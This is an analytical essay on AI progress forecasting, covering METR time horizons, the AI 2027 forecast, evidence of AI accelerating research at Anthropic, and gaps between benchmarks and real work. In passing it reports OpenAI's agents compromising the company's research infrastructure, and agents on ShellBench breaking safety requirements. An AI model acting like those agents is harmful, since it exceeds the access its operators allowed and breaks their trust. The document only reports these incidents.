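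METR replaced the suite in November. Kinniment and colleagues write in their title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. In news reports, "exponential" usually means fast and compounding, so the report doesn't show whether the doubling time has stayed constant. The longer tasks should reduce the ceiling problem, but METR estimated how long many of them would take people, and errors in those estimates can change the apparent pace.

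### Long tasks that nobody timed

Researchers or other experts estimated the lengths of 26 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, because METR had no human timings for them. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, the doubling time is wrong too, since only the newest models' horizons depend on the long tasks.

Suppose the true horizon rises from two hours to eight in a year, doubling every six months. If METR rates the long tasks at twice their true length, the horizon appears to reach 16 hours, doubling every four months. If the true horizon does reach 16 hours but METR rates the long tasks at half their true length, the horizon appears to reach only eight hours, doubling every six months.

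The first error may be more likely than the second. METR found that, on tasks with both an estimate and a human time, 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates vary that much, the tasks with the longest estimates tend to include many that METR overestimated. METR found that correcting for such errors would probably lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though it couldn't rule out zero reduction. Models before Opus 4.5 were hardly affected, so the correction would reduce the recent acceleration.

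A simpler check by METR found a smaller effect. When METR treated every task rated above eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent 50% horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours. So the long horizons can't be mainly due to METR grossly overestimating the length of the longest tasks, although this check can't detect smaller errors, such as a two-hour task rated at six.

Including the failed human attempts that METR leaves out has the opposite effect, raising horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. The doubling time hardly changed, though one might expect the inclusion to lengthen recent horizons most and speed up the trend. An error of 50% hardly affects the slope over a long period, because horizons grow so much, but it could easily create or hide an acceleration over six months, when they may grow only two- or threefold.

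### The 2025 forecast against the results

METR's 80% horizons are the best available test of the *AI 2027* forecast, which started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability. The table counts from late March 2025 and dates each model by when METR added it to its tracker. In the shrinking case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. None of the curves includes any speedup from AI helping with research.

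| Model and date | Shrinking from 4.5 months | Constant 4.5 months | Constant 7 months | METR's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 23 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 65 minutes | 60 minutes | 37 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 95 minutes | 82 minutes | 45 minutes | about 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 157 minutes | 120 minutes | 57 minutes | 186 minutes |

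Until February, the results lay between the curves for the two constant doubling times. From December, they were further below the curve for a shrinking doubling time than below the one for a constant 4.5 months. Mythos then landed above all three curves. Naam gives Mythos's 80% horizon as four hours, not 186 minutes, which would put it even further above them.

These comparisons are rough. GPT-5's 25 minutes come from the original suite and the other results from the enlarged one. The March correction also raised 80% horizons, so the first two results are probably a little low compared with the last two. The comparisons also depend on the starting date. If we count from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February 2025, the Mythos result comes 14.5 months later. The three curves then give 194, 140 and 63 minutes, and Mythos falls just below the curve with the shrinking doubling time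 instead of above it.

The seven-month pace is clearly too slow for this period, whichever date one uses. The Mythos result is good evidence of how fast horizons grew over the year, but it provides very little evidence about whether the doubling time shrank. Starting from late March, a constant doubling time of 3.7 months reaches 186 minutes exactly, and so does a first doubling of 4.2 months with each later doubling 10% shorter.

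METR's measurement of Mythos does weaken one argument for a slowdown. Readers of *METR time horizons now 10x year* had noticed that 80% horizons seemed to grow more slowly after o3. They rose from 20 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, a doubling time of around five and a half months. At that pace, the horizon would have been about an hour and a half when METR added Mythos, roughly half of what METR measured. But a single result well above the trend line could reflect a one-off jump as easily as a faster trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, always doubted that it was a one-off jump, though he calls this a valid reading of the publicly released models. He thinks Anthropic's internal models rule it out, but that argument concerns AI's effect on research.

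The curve on the *AI 2027* website, steeper than the simulation behind the forecast, did much worse. After GPT-5's results came out, a commenter under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the curve reached four hours at the end of 2025. He doubted that any model released that year would have eight times GPT-5's horizon. He was right, since Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 42 minutes. Even on METR's figure for Mythos, horizons had not reached four hours by May 2026. According to Naam, the curve reaches tasks that take months by November 2026.

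Naam also provides an indirect estimate for the period that METR's tracker doesn't cover. Among the models METR measured, each additional five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index went with about one doubling of the 80% horizon. His comparison of this estimate with OpenAI's internal data implies an 80% horizon of roughly nine hours in the autumn of 2026. The shrinking curve reaches about nine hours in October, while a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives just under five. The estimate appears to support the 2025 forecast, but it is an extrapolation that assumes a relationship found at short horizons still holds at much longer ones, which is close to what the dispute is about.

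In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and estimated that progress on the quantitative predictions was roughly 65% as fast as the scenario had projected. At that rate, a year of the scenario's progress takes about 18 months. The grade covered other benchmarks as well as horizons, including SWE-bench, which measures how well models fix real software problems. Another commenter had already noticed a shortfall on SWE-bench in August 2025, when the best score was about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out. *AI 2027* had predicted 85% by the end of that month.

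titotal later judged that the plain exponential had held up better than the superexponential curve. That is a fair reading of the results up to Opus 4.6. The two curves that start at 4.5 months were still level at GPT-5, but Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were both closer to the constant pace than to the shrinking one. Mythos is closer to the shrinking curve, but it is a single result, near the top of a suite that METR has since replaced.

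## Whether AI-assisted research is accelerating the trend

The doubling time may also shrink because better AI speeds up AI research. Faster research raises effective compute sooner, so horizons double sooner. The *AI 2027* forecast included this speedup separately from its 10% rule. In November 2026, METR published an outside estimate of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic.

### From faster research to a shorter doubling time

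If faster research permanently doubles the growth rate of effective compute, a four-month doubling time falls to two months and stays there. The doubling time keeps shrinking only if progress keeps getting faster.

Even keeping progress at twice its old pace requires more and more help from AI, because researchers make the easier discoveries first. Suppose each tenfold gain makes the next one three times as hard to find, and that without AI a company triples its research effort every year by hiring people and buying chips. The two effects cancel, so progress is steady. Then AI doubles the company's research output. The table shows the horizon's doubling time, with AI's multiplier on research output in brackets. For simplicity, it assumes that all growth in effective compute comes from research.

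| Time since AI began to help | AI's help stays the same | It grows enough to hold the pace | It grows enough to raise the pace by half each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 months (2×) | 2 months (2×) | 2 months (2×) |
| 1 year | 3.3 months (2×) | 2 months (6×) | 1.3 months (15×) |
| 2 years | 3.8 months (2×) | 2 months (18×) | 0.9 months (440×) |

If AI's help stays the same, most of the acceleration is gone within a year. The company ends up with about four times the effective compute it would otherwise have had, but returns to its old rate of growth. The exact multiple depends on how quickly research gets harder, which nobody has measured well.

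### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when such a loop can sustain an acceleration without any growth in staff or computing power. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The condition is

ε₁ + ε₂ · ε₃ > 1

Here ε₁ is the effect of existing algorithms on how fast researchers improve them, ε₂ is the effect of AI's abilities on that speed, and ε₃ is the effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities. If the total is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, growth slows unless the company adds people or chips. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, ε₁ alone is well below 1, so the total can reach 1 only if AI's help makes up the difference.

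Cunningham and colleagues measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They found that for the feedback loop between AI and AI research to sustain itself, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. A rough calculation from engineers' reports put the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. At 15 points a year, a 9% gain per point multiplies productivity by 3.6 annually, and a 15% gain multiplies it by eight. They concluded in September that the loop was too weak to sustain itself, but that it was getting stronger and might cross the threshold soon.

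A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress permanently. A gain of 9% where 15% is needed gives the loop a strength of 0.6. Roughly speaking, each unit of progress leads AI to add another 0.6 of a unit, which leads to another 0.36, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

If staff and computing power keep growing at their old rates and the loop's strength stays at 0.6, progress settles at 2.5 times the pace it would have without AI, and the doubling time stops shrinking. At the threshold, a strength of 1, the series has no finite sum and progress keeps speeding up. The doubling time would also shrink while a weaker loop was gaining strength, so a few years of acceleration don't show that the loop has reached the threshold.

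*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) draws the same distinction with a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. In that model, progress can be rapid without any self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before progress visibly accelerates.

Ramez Naam, who was more sceptical, argued in September that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to reach the threshold, whereas the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues implies about 1.7 times. A loop at a tenth to a fifth of the required strength would raise the long-run pace by only 11% to 25%, so the disagreement matters even if both are right that the loop was below the threshold.

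An acceleration can also end because AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each cost 1 unit, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, but it cannot fall below 1 unless the other process gets cheaper too. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work whose results are cheap to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and less with new model designs. Benchmark scores might then improve much faster than AI's usefulness in the wider economy.

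### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They examined benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

Mowshowitz quotes METR's main conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also gives the results of METR's alternative calculations. The last column below assumes that the horizon previously doubled every four months and that its growth speeds up in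 proportion to the index's growth.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | 2 times (1.3 to 3) | 2 months (1.3 to 3.1) |
| AECI, with 95% interval | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | 2.1 months (1.4 to 2.7) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 1.4 to 3.6 months |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times | 2.9 months |

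METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would raise the pace to 1.7 times the old one. Sustaining that pace permanently would require the loop to have a strength of about 0.4, which is well above Naam's range but below the 0.6 implied by Cunningham and colleagues. A temporary burst would require less. METR also thinks that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, so the acceleration may have started for a different reason than the one that sustains it now.

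Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that details of the speedup were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis within weeks.

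Anthropic had been more cautious in its August risk report, where it judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, 2026). METR reviewed a private version of the report and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

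The AECI could exaggerate the change because it consists of tasks that are easy to verify. According to Infobae, METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case the comparison would overstate the recent speedup. The AECI result is still reasonable evidence that progress at Anthropic sped up, but the claim that AI caused this rests mainly on METR's judgment of data that nobody else can see.

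### Why the public index looks steady

Epoch AI's own index shows no comparable change. The best score among public models rose by a nearly constant 14 to 16 points a year from 2024 to September 2026. Epoch AI attributed the earlier acceleration, in 2024, to reasoning models. Naam found that five points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon for the models METR had measured. If that ratio holds, 15 points a year gives a doubling time of four months. At 1.9 times that pace, the doubling time would be about two months.

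Unreleased models explain part of the difference. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, METR's data included three that finished training between July and October. These models are also why Mowshowitz rejects the idea of a one-off jump at Claude Mythos.

But a delay in releasing models can keep an acceleration out of the public index only briefly. If every company released its models three months after training them, a change of pace in October 2025 would have appeared in the index by January 2026. Unreleased models can explain a steady index through September only if the delay grew or most of the acceleration came late. Adding the newest models also raised the estimate for Anthropic only slightly, from 1.7 (published with Claude Haiku 5.5) to 1.9.

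The difference may also come partly from comparing one company with the industry's leaders. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested after the Mythos jump that Anthropic had lagged on the ECI and might simply have caught up. Suppose the industry's best score rises 15 points in a year, and Anthropic starts eight points behind and draws level. Anthropic's score rises 23 points, about 1.5 times the industry's pace, even though the industry's best score is rising no faster than before.

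Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to its own benchmarks than to Epoch AI's, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested about Mythos. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes all developers, which also suggests an effect specific to Anthropic. METR says Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The second explanation is the opposite of the one proposed for Mythos, and the public evidence doesn't settle which is right.

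### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, calculated this the day after the report came out. AI's help with research speeds up algorithmic progress but not the growth in training compute. If algorithms supply a share s of the growth in effective compute, they must improve (1 + s)/s times as fast to double that growth. That is three times as fast if s is one half, and 2.5 times if it is two thirds.

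Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If computing power stays the same, tripling algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour. The table applies this to several speedups, assuming that s is one half and that the doubling time starts at four months. It does not account for research getting harder over time.

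| Speedup of researchers | Speedup of algorithmic progress | Overall pace | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 3.3 months |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times | 2.7 months |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times | 2 months |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times | 1.8 months |

Cotra estimates that Anthropic would now need a speedup of perhaps ten times, with wide uncertainty, because a year of faster progress has also made the remaining discoveries harder. She compares this to every researcher having ten days for each calendar day. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model gave a similar figure, estimating that it made them around 12 times as productive. That was about double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers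 and because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees.

Other estimates were much lower. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) argued that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said that even a fourfold speedup was very unlikely.

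If the speedup is about twofold, AI's help explains an overall pace only 1.2 times the old one, and METR's 80% figure is far too high. If it is about tenfold, researchers sped up enormously within months, even though METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. METR's interviewees described an acceleration that came mainly from AI assistance. Assistance could still produce a large speedup, but the intermediate measures that could confirm one are redacted.

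### One faster pace or a continuing acceleration

Cotra argues that the gains could compound, since better AI would speed up researchers further. Her simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, though she doesn't present this as certain. Mowshowitz sees no clear bottleneck, and he quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

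The main AECI estimate can't show whether the acceleration is continuing, because it compares one average rate with another. Suppose Anthropic's index rose 15 points a year until October 2025. If the rate then jumped to 28.5 points a year, the average over the following year would be 1.9 times the old pace, but it would be the same if the rate climbed steadily from 15 to 42. Halfway through the year, the two paths would be about three points apart, which is less than one doubling of the horizon. By the end, the doubling time would be 2.1 months after the jump, compared with 1.4 months and still falling under the steady climb.

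Some evidence hints at a gradual rise. The published estimates went from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9 within about six weeks as Anthropic added newer models, though the wide intervals make this weak evidence. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reprints METR's reasons for thinking it may have underestimated the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates have risen further recently. The staff polls would also point to a rise if a doubling of self-reported productivity in a few months meant that AI's real help was growing equally fast.

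For now, the evidence favors a faster exponential at Anthropic over a continuing superexponential. For the industry, the public index through September supports neither a second acceleration nor a shrinking doubling time. Even a proven feedback loop at Anthropic would not be evidence that d, the AI Futures Model's difficulty factor, is below 1, because the loop only makes effective compute grow faster.

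## Whether benchmark horizons predict performance on real work

To predict when AI will automate coding, a forecaster needs a threshold, the task horizon at which AI can take over the work, and a curve for how the horizon grows. METR measures horizons on benchmark tasks rather than on the real projects that an AI company's programmers work on. If AI does worse on real projects than on benchmark tasks of the same length, the forecaster has to raise the threshold or find a separate curve for real work.

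How much this matters depends on whether the gap between the two is constant. Suppose AI's horizon on real work is always a tenth of its benchmark horizon. Ten is about 2 to the power 3.3, so real work runs 3.3 doublings behind, which is about 13 months if horizons double every four months. In general, a gap of G times causes a delay of

D · log₂ G

where D is the doubling time. The delay is the same at every point on the curve. It is shorter if the doubling time shrinks. Under the 10% rule, with a first doubling of four months, a tenfold gap costs only about four months once the horizon has doubled ten times.

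A widening gap between benchmark and real-work horizons distorts forecasts more than a constant one. If the benchmark horizon doubles every four months and the real-work horizon every eight, a tenfold gap grows to 80-fold in two years. METR's chart would then overstate the growth rate for real work, and adding a fixed delay to the forecast would not correct the error.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

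The most detailed data on how often agents succeed at real research tasks comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), which covers requests that its researchers gave to coding agents between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. It grouped the rest by the estimated time a human would need. Success rates generally rose, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

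In November, a second OpenAI report with the same main title extended the series to October, using a revised method. The report estimated how often agents finished tasks without human intervention, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

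These rates don't measure quite the same thing as METR's. A researcher might interrupt an agent to change the request, even though the agent would have finished the original task. The rates can also overstate success, since work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out.

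Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for running finished models. If researchers split their requests equally between the two, the overall success rate would be 52%. If they shifted to 30% monitoring and 70% coding, it would fall to 41% without any change in the agents.

OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The bias could go in either direction, because researchers may have learned which requests agents handle well, or they may have become more ambitious. Individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, have clearly become more ambitious. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the share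 who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold in the first half of 2026. Comparing tasks of similar length removes some of this effect, but a four-hour request in October may still be harder than one in March.

### Sixteen minutes against nine hours

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Ramez Naam used the company data to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's research tasks and about nine minutes for Google's. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools agents use.

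He then compared these horizons with those implied by the famous charts. For the benchmark comparison, he used his ratio of five ECI points to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The delays below assume that each gap is constant and that horizons double every four months.

| Comparison | Gap | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| METR's chart, extrapolated, against OpenAI's tasks | 33 times | 20 months |
| METR's chart, extrapolated, against Google's tasks | 41 times | 21 months |
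| *AI 2027* curve against real tasks | more than 100 times | more than 26 months |

Part of the gap comes from the units. METR's contractors were new to the code they worked on, and Naam notes that METR expected a specialist to be perhaps ten times faster. An agent that did equally well on both kinds of task could therefore have a benchmark horizon ten times longer than its horizon in specialists' time. The messiness of real work would then account for the remaining factor of three or four. But OpenAI's September report describes its unit only as the estimated time a human would take, so it's unclear how much of the gap the difference in units explains.

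The forecasters had also allowed for a gap between benchmarks and real work, as Naam acknowledges. Lifland's 2025 forecast converted six months of real company work into a requirement of ten years on METR's tasks, a factor of 20. Replacing that with a factor of 33 or 41 adds about one doubling at most, or three to four months. A forecast that starts from Naam's 16 minutes of real work should also use the original six-month requirement, because comparing 16 minutes with ten years of benchmark work would count the same gap twice.

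The hundredfold figure for *AI 2027* is the gap between benchmarks and real work multiplied by the scenario's error about benchmarks. If the gap is about 33-fold, the error is at least threefold. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, have raised their estimate of the pace of progress from 65% to about 75% of what the scenario projected, based on preliminary data from July. The scenario could still be very wrong about task length, because its curve was so steep by late 2026 that a delay of a few months greatly changes the length it projects for a given date.

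Google's data cover only one period, so they can't show whether its gap is growing. More broadly, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for its new model, finds no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, although some parts are becoming automated with people still involved.

### Whether the gap is widening

Naam accepts that a large gap alone wouldn't refute the forecasts, since even a hundredfold gap is only seven doublings. His more serious claim is that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, he writes, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* curve would predict.

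Four months is a short period for a test. If the horizon doubled every four months, a horizon of 16 minutes in October would have been eight minutes in June, compared with 16 minutes if there had been no growth. During this period, OpenAI also imposed security restrictions after its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July. Teams had to reconfigure their workflows, which may have made some agent tasks harder for reasons unrelated to the models.

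OpenAI's success rates for March and October allow a rough check over seven months. Two success rates are enough to determine METR's curve. The table uses task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups, the geometric midpoint of each range. Its last two rows show the horizon after excluding a tenth of all requests, on the assumption that these were impossible or too vague for anyone to fulfil.

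| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50%, without impossible requests | 1 hour | 3 hours | 4.4 months |
| 80%, without impossible requests | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |

The 50% horizon on real tasks nearly kept pace with benchmarks. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. At five points per doubling, that is a doubling every 3.7 months.

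The 80% horizon grew much more slowly, as Naam found, but the estimate is uncertain. Agents succeeded at less than half the tasks in both groups, so estimating an 80% horizon requires extending the curve to much shorter tasks. Because the published percentages are rounded, March's figure could be anywhere from nine to 17 minutes. The estimate depends even more on how many requests are assumed to be impossible. If a fifth were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed at only 80% of all requests, and an ordinary agent would have no 80% horizon, however much it improved. Naam says that his allowance for such problems leaves his overall conclusions largely unchanged, but in this calculation a 10% allowance halves the 80% horizon's doubling time.

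Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, the 80% horizon would reach a working month in late 2029 if it doubles every four months, in 2033 if it doubles every nine, and in 2041 if it doubles every 19. OpenAI's data are good evidence that benchmark horizons can't be read as horizons for real work. They are weaker evidence that the gap between the two is widening, and that evidence comes mostly from the 80% horizon.

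### Tasks that are easy to score

The gap could plausibly widen. METR scores most of its tasks automatically, and developers can train models by reinforcement learning on any task that a program can score. Kwa makes this point in his note for METR on the method's limitations. To avoid overstating real-world performance, METR would in effect have to build more realistic training tasks than the AI companies do, which is hard. If developers keep expanding this kind of training, models could improve faster on scorable tasks than on the rest of a researcher's work.

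Much of that work is hard to score. Lee observes that workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that goals change, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. He expects these complications to matter more on tasks that take weeks or months, so the abilities researchers can measure may increasingly diverge from the ones they care about.

METR's November suite has begun to test such work. On tasks with checkable answers, the trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Naam cites Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's index that the most powerful available models had horizons of 30 to 40 hours. The extrapolations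 therefore seem to predict benchmark results fairly well.

The models did much worse on tasks that needed judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the results, but said much more work was needed.

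These results show a gap that the length of a task doesn't explain. They can't yet show how fast the gap is changing, because a success rate of zero gives forecasters no horizon and so no trend to extend. GPT-3 also scored zero on METR's longer software tasks, which later models learned to do, so a zero today doesn't mean progress has stopped.

### Where the horizon has no clear meaning

Even among tasks that METR can score, horizons differ widely between fields. Horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If both fields improve equally fast, at four months per doubling, visual computer use is 21 to 27 months behind. Physical work is further behind. Kwa put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

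AI's weakness at making coffee hardly matters to a forecast of automated coding. Visual computer use might matter more, because some development work involves looking at charts and interfaces. A forecast for the automation of all work would have to use the field where AI improves most slowly, among those people can't avoid, and METR's main chart doesn't measure that field.

Some collections of tasks may not have a meaningful horizon. SWE-Lancer is an OpenAI benchmark of paid freelance software jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found models were no less likely to succeed at expensive jobs than at cheap ones. Kwa doesn't know why. If success really doesn't depend on length, the curve in METR's formula is flat, and there is no length at which the success rate crosses 50%.

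All the tasks in the suite Kwa described are self-contained and involve no repeated exchanges with a person, while most human projects that last months require people to work together. Kwa's question of whether an AI with a three-year horizon would still need a manager's usual feedback therefore has no right answer. That makes any particular threshold of several years hard to defend, even if the curve up to it is correct.

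Testing such projects would also be expensive. METR pays its human programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR would also have to find experienced people who could leave their jobs for a month.

Doubling the horizon also doesn't halve the work that people have to do. An AI that needs help half as often will probably get stuck in more complicated ways. For example, if a better AI reduces the interventions a project needs from four of 15 minutes each to two of 25 minutes each, human labour falls only from 60 minutes to 50. To estimate how much a longer horizon speeds up research, Kwa would need to know how long people spend writing requests, waiting, checking the results and doing the remaining work themselves, none of which METR's pass rates measure.

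### Success half the time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a 50% success rate is a low bar for many jobs. He was writing in May 2026, when METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm online. He considers reliability the main weakness of generative AI, and METR's best-known chart doesn't measure it. He also disputed that Mythos had exhausted METR's tasks, because there was still plenty of room for improvement at an 80% success threshold and more at 95%.

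He conceded that METR's 80% chart has the same general shape at a much lower level. This is the usual answer to the objection, and a strong one for forecasts. If the 80% horizon is always between a sixth and a fourth of the 50% horizon, as it was in 2025, the stricter standard delays every milestone by eight to ten months at the recent pace but doesn't change the growth rate or the shape of the curve.

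But nobody can extend that answer to very high success rates. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in every range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were impossible, every model would fail at least 2% of the time, and METR would report a 99% horizon of zero. Marcus is therefore right that no data show whether horizons at 95% or 99% success will follow the same trend.

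ShellBench, a test of everyday office and personal tasks, suggests that AI agents are still unreliable. Agents handle emails, calendars and receipts, with outdated information and phishing attempts mixed in. Leading agents failed more than a third of their attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report. GPT-6 Astra did best but passed all three identical runs on fewer than half the tasks. About a tenth of the attempts that reached the correct result still broke at least one safety requirement. ShellBench doesn't produce a task horizon, so these results can't be placed on METR's chart, but they show how much a success rate depends on what counts as success.

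How much reliability matters for automating research depends largely on how long it takes to check the agent's output. A reader of Marcus's essay pointed out that an agent with a 50% success rate can transform research if a person reviews its output, but be a disaster if the output goes straight to customers. Suppose a task takes a person 16 hours, the agent succeeds half the time, and the person redoes every failure from scratch. If checking takes two hours, the average human time falls to 2 + 0.5 · 16 = 10 hours. If checking takes eight hours, the average is 16 hours, and the agent saves no time.

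OpenAI's researchers seem to find the checking worthwhile. In an internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. An agent with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes can evidently be very useful, but the researchers were judging it as an assistant, and an Automated Coder would have to work without them.
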